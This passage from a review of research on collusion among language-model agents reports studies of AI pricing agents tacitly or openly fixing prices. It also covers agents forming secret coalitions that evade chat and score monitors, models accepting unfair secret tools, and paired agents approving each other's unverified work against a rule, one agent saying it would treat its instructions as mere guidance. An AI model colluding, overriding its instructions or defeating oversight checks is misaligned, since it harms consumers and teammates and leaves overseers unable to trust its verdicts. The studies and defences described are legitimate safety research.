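When the agents weren't shown their rival's price, the Qwen models earned much more with a fixed partner than with shuffled partners in every block. When they were shown the price, the effect was small in the larger model and disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with the smaller one. The 7B model's profits with a fixed partner were only a little above the 0.38 of random play, so most of the gap between its fixed and shuffled results comes from the shuffled agents' low profits.

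Unlike the table, a model could still punish its rival when the rival's price is left out. It sees its own sales, and because demand in this market has no random component, it could work out the rival's exact price from them.

The shuffled models also saw a more confusing history because it mixed rounds with three different rivals. When the researchers showed the 7B model only its past rounds with its current partner, Δ for shuffled agents rose from 0.04 to 0.25. This closed about half the gap to the fixed pairs, but these histories were also older, which may itself have affected the result.

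Mistral and OLMo charged high prices whether or not they kept the same partner. Mistral's profit was already so close to the monopoly level that a fixed partner could hardly have raised it, but OLMo's had some room to rise and still showed no effect. To check that the 14B Qwen model responds to its rival, the researchers paired it with a seller that always charged the competitive price, and Qwen stayed near that price. They did not run this check on Mistral or OLMo, so those models' high prices may have had nothing to do with their rivals.

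## Price rings and private coalitions among language-model agents

Some of the language models that Arslan and colleagues tested charged high prices even without a fixed partner, for unclear reasons. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, looked for reasons in the notes that pricing models write to themselves. The models in this study could see each other's prices but could not exchange messages.

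### Sellers that cannot talk

Fish and colleagues used the market from Calvano and colleagues' experiment but replaced the two Q-learners with two copies of GPT-4. Before each of 300 rounds, each seller received a prompt with its production cost, a price ceiling, and up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. The prompt also included the plans and insights the seller had written in the previous round, because the model keeps no memory between calls. The seller then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. The prompt did not describe customer demand or identify the rival as a program.

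Fish and colleagues instructed every seller to maximise long-run profit, then added one of two further instructions. In one version, which we call the profit prompt, they added that the seller "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, the sales prompt, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. They ran each version 21 times.

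Over the last 50 rounds, prices and profits were above the competitive level with both prompts. The profit prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to the monopoly level. Sellers with this prompt consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether a lower price usually sells more, so the prompt didn't raise prices by hiding information from them.

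The Q-learners had needed 850,000 rounds on average, while the language models needed fewer than 300 because they started with general knowledge about business. In the 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results they found with GPT-4 also hold for the newer GPT-5.2. The results also hold when demand is noisy or unequal, and when the two firms use different pricing agents.

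### Notes about price wars

The sellers' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues compared the meaning of these 239 sentences with two reference phrases, one about avoiding a price war and one about starting one, and 221 were closer to the first. Sellers with the profit prompt wrote about 60% of those 221.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers went back to an early round of a finished run and replaced one seller's plans with a single sentence, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops because they might start a price war. They also erased the seller's insights, in case these contradicted the new plan. The seller then set a substantially higher price than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting had the opposite effect.

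This shows that the notes influence the price. But only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war, so concerns about price wars can hardly explain all of the high prices. Fish and colleagues call these concerns a contributing factor.

They also found that a seller tended to follow its rival's price cuts and increases, with the effect fading over several rounds. The response was stronger with the profit prompt. This pattern is consistent with punishment of price cuts, but also with the ordinary competitive response that Arslan and colleagues subtracted in their test.

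### Sellers that differ

Two copies of one model with the same prompt are an easy case for collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) started from such a pair, using open-source models that valued the future equally. In a typical run, the two tried out various prices for about 75 rounds and then both settled just below $1.80. The paper then made the sellers different from each other:

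| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Equally patient, same data | 22% |
| Unequal patience | 10% |
| Unequal access to data | 7% |

Collusion broke down when more language models competed or when a language model faced a Q-learner, but not when a 32-billion-parameter model was paired with a 14-billion-parameter one. With only ten runs per setting, the directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when firms used different agents, so some differences between agents evidently matter more than others.

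The number of competitors also mattered in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, where language models bid in repeated auctions without communicating. They colluded in small auctions and went back to competing as more bidders joined. Sellers with several products can also avoid competing by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, firms run by language models came to monopolise particular goods without being told to divide the market.

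### Two firms, one model

Fish and colleagues made sure that their sellers' queries would not become training data, because otherwise training could have served as a hidden channel between the sellers. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, worked out mathematically what could happen if a developer does train on such data. In their model, two firms ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price, and both follow its advice. The payoffs are those of Alice and Bob's investment game, with the growth factor now called r. With r = 1.5, they are:

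| | Firm 2 charges high | Firm 2 charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 charges high** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Firm 1 charges low** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

In each round, the language model is in a high-price mode with probability θ and otherwise in a low-price mode. It advises each firm separately, and each recommendation matches the mode with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. At ρ = 0.5, the advice is random. The developer periodically retrains the model on both firms' results. Retraining raises θ if firms that charged the high price earned more on average than firms that charged the low price, and lowers it if they earned less.

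Suppose that θ is one half. The two firms then get the same advice with probability ρ² + (1 − ρ)². At ρ = 0.85, this is 74.5%, so the average profits are

high price: 0.745 × 3 + 0.255 × 1.5 = 2.62

low price: 0.745 × 2 + 0.255 × 3.5 = 2.38

The high price looks better, so retraining makes the model recommend it more often. At ρ = 0.75, the firms get the same advice only 62.5% of the time. The high price then averages 2.44 and the low price 2.56, so retraining shifts the model's recommendations toward the low price.

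The high price has the advantage at θ = ½ if the firms' prices match more often than 1/r of the time, here two thirds. In terms of output fidelity, this gives Cao and Hu's critical threshold:

ρ_c = [1 + √((2 − r)/r)] / 2

For r = 1.5, ρ_c is about 0.789. Below this threshold, the model ends up recommending low prices whatever its initial tendency. Above it, the initial value of θ determines which of two stable outcomes the market reaches. At ρ = 0.85, a model that starts with θ below 0.154 drifts to competitive prices, while one that starts above 0.154 drifts to θ = 0.846. θ settles below 1 because, when nearly everyone charges the high price, the rare firm with a low price almost always undercuts its rival and earns 3.5. With perfect fidelity, such undercutting never happens, and θ goes to 1 from any starting point between 0 and 1.

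In the collusive outcome at ρ = 0.85, each firm charges the high price about 74% of the time, and the two prices differ in about a quarter of the rounds. An investigator looking for identical prices could therefore miss the collusion.

These results assume that each retraining uses a very large amount of data. With less data, chance can lead the model to the competitive outcome. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each batch size, starting from θ = ½ with ρ = 0.85. The share that ended in collusion was 15% when the model retrained after every round, 70% after every four rounds, 95% after every 16 and 100% after every 64. Infrequent retraining therefore makes collusion more likely if the model starts with a strong enough tendency towards high prices.

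In any round, the low price earns a firm 0.5 more than the high price, whatever the other firm does. As with the sellers in Douglas et al., the low price looks worse on average only because the firms' prices tend to match.

The common mode is therefore the crucial assumption. If the language model drew a new mode for each firm, the firms' prices would be unrelated, and the high price would average 0.5 less at every value of θ. Retraining would then always lead to low prices. So a general leaning towards high prices is not enough, and the advice to the two firms must also be correlated. Cao and Hu assume this correlation. Two firms that sent identical questions to a model without randomness would get identical answers, but real firms have different costs and sales histories, which could weaken the correlation.

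Firms often remove randomness from a model's output to keep prices consistent, which raises ρ. According to Cao and Hu's revised version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), using different AI providers, adding noise to the recommendations, and following them less closely all push the market back towards competition. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* uses a separate theoretical model and also finds that consumers do worse when firms' algorithms make correlated predictions. Firms have more reason to accept less accurate predictions in exchange for coordination when consumers are more sensitive to price.

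### Sellers that can talk

Sellers can coordinate more directly when they can chat. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, found that prices in a two-seller market run with English and Portuguese prompts stayed above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Communication strengthened the effect, and the prompt language also influenced the outcome.

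Lech Mazur's 2025 auction experiment compared 13 models, and models from several developers formed cartels over an optional chat channel. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes games of eight rounds with three buyers and three sellers. Each trader submitted a secret bid or asking price, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint of their prices. OpenAI's o3 then read the records of each game and gave an "illegality score" out of 10. The table shows how often the score was 7 or higher.

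| Developer | Share of games, by model |
|---|---|
| xAI | 75% for Grok 4, 30% for Grok 3 Mini (high reasoning), 19% for Grok 3 (no reasoning) |
| DeepSeek | 71% for R1, 26% for V3 |
| OpenAI | 62% for o4-mini, 51% for o3, 23% for GPT-4o |
| Alibaba | 57% for Qwen-3 235B |
| Mistral | 47% for Medium 3 |
| Google | 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 36% for Claude Opus 4, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4 (both without reasoning) |

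These percentages depend on what o3 classified as illegal, and o3 was one of the models it graded. They also don't measure how far prices rose. Many of the messages leave little doubt about collusion, though. In one game, o4-mini wrote that it would ask for 79, told the other sellers to ask for at least 80 so that it would get the trade, and promised to rotate in the next round.

In some games, sellers could not chat with other sellers, nor buyers with other buyers, and sellers made deals with buyers. For example, Claude Opus 4 agreed to ask for 40 while one buyer bid 64, so that they traded at 52, and they repeated this six times. The analyst model scored this game 9 out of 10. In most markets, a buyer and a seller who agree on a price are just trading, but this arrangement helped the pair get matched ahead of other traders, so it looks more like a clique than a price ring.

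In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested newer models in a pricing game, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

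Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still colluded, matching each other's prices to the penny through a public board that listed everyone's offers. The report doesn't give price levels or the number of runs for this game, so the result is hard to judge. Sellers with equal costs and similar products would also charge the same price under perfect competition, so matching prices are evidence of collusion only if they are well above cost.

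Anthropic suggests that competition can disappear because copies of a model tend to act alike. But acting alike lowered the total reward of Anthropic's agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, where they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time.

### Coalitions inside a team

Rival sellers gain directly from higher prices, whereas the agents in Colosseum, a testing framework by Nakamura and colleagues, are all supposed to work towards one score. Their tasks include scheduling meetings, dividing up software work and arranging transfers of hospital patients. The agents discuss their plans over several rounds before acting. Because the score is a sum of known parts, the researchers can calculate how it would have changed if some agents had acted differently.

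The team's loss, which they call regret, is the best joint score minus the score it achieved. An agent's own regret is the most it could have earned by changing only its own action, minus what it did earn. The coalition's advantage is then

average regret of outsiders − average regret of members

If two members each lost 1 compared with their best choice, and two outsiders lost 3 and 5, the advantage is the outsiders' average loss minus the members' average loss, or 4 − 1 = 3. A separate language model, GPT-5.4, also reads the messages and rates how collusive they sound on a scale from 0 to 5. Nakamura and colleagues checked these ratings against people's judgements.

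The main experiment compared a team in which two agents had a secret channel with a team that had only a public one. It covered 19 models, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions for the pair to maximise its own reward.

| Change with the secret channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage increased | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
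| Judge's rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude unprompted. The count of 11 is weak evidence for this, because 11 or more models would move up about a third of the time if the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to move up or down. The secret channel also gave the pair another chance to plan, and the researchers say they can't fully separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy.

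Agents that planned in their messages to collude often didn't choose collusive actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, those that the judge rated higher did not tend to have a larger coalition advantage. The correlation was −0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 when the pair was told to favour itself, both too weak to mean much with so few models.

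A plan can fail because the agents coordinate badly or because no available action would carry it out. In the software tasks, for example, allies who claimed authority or offered favours to influence the others sometimes chose the same task, which hurt them both. Their regret was up to 2.8 times as high as without these tactics. Subtle misdirection, in which allies presented poor choices as helpful advice, worked more reliably.

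With ordinary instructions, more models gained an advantage than showed a clear change in their messages. A monitor that read only the chat would miss the models that gained without such a change, and one that looked only at the team's score could also miss a coalition. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to benefit themselves without lowering the joint score. When the coalition included the agent that controlled shared supplies, its members did well while the team's regret stayed at the level of an honest team. Coalitions of ordinary departments were less successful because they had fewer ways to affect the outcome. Auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

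### An unfair tool on offer

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would accept a tool for colluding when the offer openly called it secret and unfair to the other players. Four agents played one of two games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, so an ally in that seat can protect a bluff by staying silent. Whoever loses a challenge moves closer to elimination. In Cleanup, players pick apples, which stop growing unless someone cleans the river. Players can also temporarily freeze a neighbour.

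The researchers offered one agent either a secret chat channel or a secret hint on strategy. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who could also accept or refuse. Neither agent faced a penalty for refusing. Of the twelve models tested, ten accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging in their explanations that the tool was unfair. The other two responded differently depending on the offer:

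| Offer | Qwen2.5-72B accepted | Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Secret channel, described as unfair | 0% | 0% |
| Secret hint, described as unfair | 0% | 0% |
| Secret channel, neutral description | 58% | 100% |
| Secret hint, neutral description | 90% | 49% |
| Analysis tool available to everyone | 100% | 0% |
| Guidance tool available to everyone | 100% | 0% |

A model that refuses an offer labelled unfair may therefore still accept the same tool under another description. Zeng and Rudzicz saw the same pattern in four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

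The last two rows make the results harder to interpret. The ten models that accepted the secret tools also accepted the fair ones 95–100% of the time, so they may accept any help they are offered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused even the fair tools, so its refusals are not good evidence that it objected to unfairness. Only Qwen2.5-72B distinguished fair from unfair tools, and only when the description pointed out the unfairness.

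Accepting a hint did not always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for 97% of the hints it accepted. Claude always refused such invitations, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's hint offers led to an active tool. GPT-4.1 could not ask another agent after a refusal, but it might well have found a willing partner if it had been allowed a second attempt.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested how the tools affected play, using four small open models. Allies coordinated against the other players, and rewards became persistently less equal. The hint in Liar's Bar was to challenge the other players instead of allies, so agents that did this were following instructions. Agents chose what to write in the channel, which makes it the better test of emergent collusion.

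### Instructions or opportunity

Zeng and Rudzicz tested how much the goal in the prompt affects acceptance by removing the instruction to maximise survival and points while still offering the two secret tools, a channel and a hint. Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted both every time, and the eight open models behaved as before. GPT-4.1 kept accepting the channel, but its acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell from 100% to 68% for the channel and to 24% for the hint. Most of these models therefore didn't need an explicit goal to accept the tools, though the rules and scoring remained in the prompt, so the agents could still tell what counted as winning.

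The prompts in the pricing experiments always set profit as the goal, and their wording affected how high prices rose. The way a prompt describes the setting can also affect cooperation. Cao and Hu cite an experiment in which language models cooperated 98% of the time when the prompt presented a game as a real business situation, and 37% of the time when it presented the same rules as an imaginary world.

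An explicit ban would test more directly how far instructions can prevent collusion. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* leaves open whether agents would obey a rule against coordinating prices, look for loopholes or accept lower profits. Zeng and Rudzicz found that models accepted secret tools less often when the offer raised ethical concerns, which suggests such wording would have some effect.

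Private channels seem to do more harm when agents already have something to gain from colluding. In Anthropic's study, sellers that each sought their own profit used a private channel to agree on minimum prices within three rounds. In Colosseum, where ordinary instructions gave every agent the same goal, only two of 19 models sounded clearly more collusive with a secret channel. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tasks.

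## Pairs of language models that stop checking each other's work

The coalitions in Colosseum formed inside a larger team and could gain at their teammates' expense, but two agents can also subvert their instructions with no other agents involved. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) had pairs of language models do a series of tasks and judge each other's results under a rule they couldn't satisfy. The pairs obeyed the rule at first, but most ended up breaking it by approving each other's work.

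### A log that never fits

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, reused the experiment unchanged. In each of ten episodes, two agents, Alice and Bob, do separate tasks with software tools, such as checking a program for bugs or searching a database, and the software logs every step. The agents then send each other five messages of up to 200 characters, and each decides whether to accept or reject the other's work. Under the experiment's rule, an agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete log. Most logs are 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, so they never fit into the messages, and the rule permits only rejection.

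Agents earn more on average by accepting each other's work than by rejecting it. Both agents receive 10 points for each of the two verdicts that matches whether the work was right. If Bob's work is right with probability p, Alice's verdict earns 10p on average if she accepts and 10(1 − p) if she rejects. Luo and colleagues' agents solved 87% of their tasks, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting 1.3. Under the prompt, the agents must maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so the rule takes priority over the reward.

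After every episode, the agents learn whether each verdict was correct. Each agent then writes a private note about why it earned its reward and adds the note to its history.

### How often both agents accept

Shi and colleagues ran ten models on 50 task sequences each and called an episode collusive if both agents accepted. Luo and colleagues report that 93.6% of the runs had at least one collusive episode. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that collusion became a norm in 79% of cases and that both agents accepted in 66% of all episodes.

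Shi and colleagues published their records, and Luo and colleagues rescored ten of the 50 sequences. In the last column below, collusion counts as lasting if both agents accept in at least one episode up to the sixth and then in every later episode, with at most one exception.

| Model | Episodes in which both accepted | Runs with at least one such episode | Runs in which it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
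| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 90% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 40% | 10% |
| Average | 63% | 92% | 77% |

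The averages are close to the newspaper's figures, although they cover only a fifth of the sequences. Skill at the tasks did not protect against collusion. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 91.5%, and both of its agents accepted in 82% of episodes. An agent that obeys the rule is told more often that its verdict was wrong when its partner's work is better.

### Three routes

In Luo and colleagues' runs with Qwen3.6-27B, no agent accepted in the first episode, but more than half had accepted by the third and all had by the sixth. An agent had a 30% chance of giving in after its first mistaken rejection and an 83% chance after its third. One agent concluded in a note, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing".

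Agents usually wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted. A language model that judged the notes in the published records found this order in 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents. Qwen3.6 agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 63.8% of the time after such a note, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. The notes may not have caused the change, because an agent already inclined to accept would probably write that down.

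Rzeczpospolita describes three ways in which a pair reached mutual acceptance, each typical of a different model:

| Route | Model in which it was typical | Share of that model's cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agents agree in their messages that both will accept | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90% |
| One agent accepts and earns the reward, and the other follows | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% |
| Both relax the rule in parallel without mentioning it | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% |

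The second route requires no persuasion because each agent gets feedback on both verdicts. An agent that still rejects can see that its partner's acceptance was correct and earned them points.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) divides Shi and colleagues' cases into only two types, explicit agreement and private relaxation of the rule. The second would cover both routes that don't involve an agreement.

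### After the reward stops

Cahyono asked what keeps collusion going once it has formed. His version of the game used only code-checking tasks and two messages per agent. He let each pair play until both agents had accepted in two episodes, saved the pair's full history, and resumed play from that point several times, changing something different each time. He collected 15 histories from each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes.

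| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

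Pairs with no history of rewards never both accepted in any of their ten episodes. Collusion therefore needed rewards to begin, but it could continue after they ended. The notice that rewards had ended also said that the verification rule still applied. GPT-6 Luna's rate was lower after the notice, but not consistently across histories. Deleting the instruction to maximise reward made no further difference (59%).

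If partners are right 87% of the time, the penalty makes accepting worth −1.3 points on average, compared with 1.3 for rejecting. Agents that kept accepting were probably losing points, though four episodes gave them little time to learn this from the reward alone. They also received an audit message stating that they had broken the rule, but only GPT-6 Luna responded strongly to it.

Collusion was less persistent in a small test with database searches. Across five GPT-6 Luna pairs, both agents still accepted in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward stopped without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when Cahyono told them it had stopped. The main results may also overstate persistence because they include only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes.

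### Replacing one agent

To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory and left its partner's intact. After the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted unverified work, so the pair no longer colluded. The remaining agent still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. These agents kept most of the habit with a new partner, unlike pricing learners, whose profits fell when they met unfamiliar opponents.

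Collusion came back when the reward continued. Cahyono counted it as re-formed once both agents had accepted in two episodes, and compared these pairs with pairs in which he had wiped both agents' memories.

| Model | Re-formed within five episodes, one agent replaced | Re-formed within five episodes, both replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
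| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

This doesn't necessarily mean that the experienced agent led the newcomer to collude, because if one agent already accepts, only the other has to learn to. Gemini was the only model whose newcomers accepted clearly more often than agents in entirely fresh pairs (49% versus 22%). Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model from the experienced agent.

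### Which memories keep it going

Wiping both memories ended collusion in every history, but deleting only one part often did not. Cahyono made the deletions below at the moment the reward stopped without notice.

| What both agents lost | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |

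The private notes seem to matter more for starting collusion than for sustaining it. After the messages were deleted, both Gemini agents still accepted in 96% of episodes in the five pairs that had started colluding by open agreement, but in only 22% in the ten pairs that had started in other ways. Cahyono suggests that the agreements also appear elsewhere in memory, for example in the reasons for verdicts.

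A small test with five GPT-6 Luna histories limited how many past episodes the agents could remember. With their full history, both agents accepted in 72% of the ten episodes after the reward stopped. When they remembered only the last five episodes, both accepted in 24% of the first five episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next five, when the rewarded episodes were no longer in memory. Remembering recent unrewarded acceptances was not enough by itself to sustain the habit.

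The original experiment also suggests that memory contributes to collusion. Rzeczpospolita reports that deleting memory eliminated collusion, while Luo and colleagues make the weaker claim that restricting the history reduced it. Both remedies have a drawback, because agents on long tasks need their history for other reasons.

### Making the rule possible to follow

Cahyono next removed the cause of the collusion by telling the agents that the character limit no longer applied and that they could send complete logs. The collusion ended at once, without a penalty or a monitor. When he made Bob's work faulty for three episodes, Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6 Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none of it.

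Allowing agents to send complete logs may not be enough if they have to send the logs themselves. Luo and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B in a version where complete logs could be sent from the start. Only half of the verdicts came after a complete log had arrived, and in 47.5% of verdicts the agent accepted the work without one. In some of those cases a complete log had arrived in a different format, but the share was still 35% under a looser check that ignores formatting. In Cahyono's experiment, the delivery of the faulty work is listed in the settings as scripted, which may explain why his agents reliably had a log to read.

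### Training agents to wait for evidence

Luo and colleagues left the impossible rule, the feedback and the memory in place and trained the agents instead. An obvious method would be to reward correct verdicts and add a penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose that a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection costs 1 and a wrong acceptance costs 1 + λ. Accepting without evidence is then worth p − (1 − p)(1 + λ), and rejecting is worth 1 − 2p. Accepting remains the better choice unless

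λ ≥ (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

The penalty λ has to be about 11 if partners are right 87% of the time and 36 if they are right 95% of the time, so a fixed penalty stops working as the agents improve.

The training reward in PROVE depends on the evidence instead:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
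| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

An agent without the log now does better to reject, no matter how reliable its partner is. When the log is available, a correct verdict gets a higher reward than refusing to judge, so the agents don't learn to reject everything. The method also rewards each agent for solving its own task. Leaving out that reward lowered task success from 86.7% to 80.8% in a comparison after four rounds of training.

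Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes each and tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted fell from 65% to 1%, while task success hardly changed (87.0% before training and 86.5% after). When the trained agent played with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, and the untrained agent did so in 69%.

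The trained agents still heard that most of their rejections were wrong. They less often wrote notes relaxing the rule, and when they did, they accepted in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training. The training also worked when the researchers reworded the rule. But all the tests used the same game, so they don't show whether an agent trained on one verification rule would follow a different one.

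### Trust or collusion

When checking takes substantial resources, the best choice can be to leave unchecked the work of a partner that is right 87% of the time. Language models adjust how much they check based on experience. Chen (2026) tested this in *Trust Between AI Agents*, using a game where agents could pay to verify a teammate's answer and a wrong answer could be fatal. With a consistently reliable teammate, four of six models checked 60–85% less than versions of themselves without memory of earlier games. They checked more again after the teammate made mistakes.

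In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) calculated the best choice in simulated collaborations with known costs. In 32 of the 74 scenarios where an agent could test a collaborator before proceeding, the best choice was to skip the test, but six of the seven models often ran it anyway. Skipping a check is therefore not always careless. But the agents in both studies were free to decide whether to check, whereas Alice and Bob had a rule for what to do without a log.

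Several of Cahyono's results fit trust better than a conspiracy. He put ten GPT-6 Luna pairs with a history of collusion through further tests, with the reward still running:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| An auditor asks whether the complete log arrived, and an honest "no" costs the partner 10 points | No false answers in 60 |
| The partner says its work may be wrong and asks for acceptance as a favour | Accepted 2 of 27 faulty results |
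| No messages can pass between the agents | Accepted in 4 of 60 verdicts |

In the audit test, the agents accepted in 50 of 60 verdicts and then truthfully reported that the log hadn't arrived. If they had a pact to protect each other, they should have lied at least occasionally. They also almost always rejected when they had received no message, so they generally needed some evidence to accept.

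Cahyono also let agents bid for the complete log. Colluding agents offered 7.2 points on average, fresh agents 10.8, and agents that had rewarded experience but had not yet colluded 6.8. This last group had apparently learned to value the log less before they began to break the rule, much as Chen's agents paid for fewer checks once a teammate had proved reliable.

Rzeczpospolita reports another result that counts against the idea that the agents were simply seeking points. When Shi and colleagues rewarded agents for accepting work whether or not it was right, collusion fell from 72% to zero in Gemini 3.7 Flash, the only model in this test. The newspaper's explanation is that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as a way of judging the work correctly.

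In this game, Alice earns the same for accepting whether Bob accepts or rejects, so neither agent needs a promise from the other or would gain by breaking one. When both relax the rule without discussing it, they may be making the same choice independently.

Open agreements between agents are harder to explain as separate judgements by each agent. A Gemini pair in Cahyono's experiment discussed the message limit and then agreed to accept each other's work if the conclusions seemed reasonable. Some agents also knew they were breaking the rule. According to Rzeczpospolita, one Qwen3.8-27B agent wrote that its instructions required it to reject, but that it would treat them as guidance and accept to maximise its reward.

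Trust in a particular partner should also disappear when that partner is replaced. Cahyono told some GPT-6 Luna agents that Bob was new and had no memory of the earlier episodes. They accepted the new Bob's work 73% of the time, as often as agents that weren't told about the replacement. The agents had evidently come to trust short summaries from any sender.

That trust was poorly founded, at least with Qwen3.6-27B. In Luo and colleagues' runs before training, agents accepted 21 of 26 faulty results (81%) and 124 of 174 correct ones (71%). There were too few faulty results for the difference to mean much, but nothing suggests that the summaries helped the agents tell good work from bad. The agents' decisions were usually right because most of the work they checked was correct.

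Cahyono thinks the habit began as a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule, and that the problem is its persistence. Once the reward has stopped, rejecting a partner's work carries no penalty, so the agents have no reason left to break the rule. His comparison with pairs that never received a reward is incomplete, because those pairs also never heard whether their verdicts were correct and so could not learn that their partners were usually right. Testing pairs that receive this information but no points would show whether the reward or the partner's record changes the agents' behaviour.

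Two agents that agree to accept each other's work without checking it meet the broad definition of collusion, because together they defeat an instruction. The term fits less well when each agent relaxes the rule on its own. The behaviour is only partly emergent because, although nobody told the agents to break the rule, the designers' reward favoured breaking it whenever the partner's work was right.

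## How language-model agents favour their group and choose whom to link with

Alice and Bob trusted each other's summaries because the work behind them had usually turned out right. A language model can also favour another agent just because they share a label. Simple copying agents took many generations to develop this bias, but a language model can show it on its first move, before it has learned anything about the other agents.

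### The minimal-group experiment

Around 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues asked how little it takes for people to favour their own group. They sorted participants by something trivial, such as their taste in abstract painters, and had each one divide rewards between two others. The participants knew only which group each recipient belonged to, and they could not give anything to themselves. They still favoured their own group. Psychologists call this a minimal-group experiment because the members of a group share no history, beliefs or contact.

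Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, repeated the experiment with 64 agents, all running GPT-4o mini. The prompts described the agents as students at one school and assigned them to two groups. In each trial, an agent set the points for two other students by choosing one of 13 columns. Low-numbered columns favoured the first student, column 7 treated both equally, and high-numbered ones favoured the second. When the two students came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group.

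| Cost of favouring the first student | Points in column 1 | Points in column 7 | Average choice, both from own group | Average choice, one from each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other student loses about twice as much | 12, −21 | 0, 0 | 6.78 | 4.67 |
| Other student loses the same amount | 18, 6 | 12, 12 | 6.84 | 4.17 |
| Other student loses about half as much | 19, −14 | −2, −2 | 6.78 | 2.84 |

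Agents favoured their own group most when this harmed the other student least, and their choices became more lopsided over repeated trials. When Wang and colleagues told them that the other group consisted of humans, the averages returned to about 7. Some favouritism came back when the researchers gave the agents reason to doubt that the humans were real.

### When giving costs something

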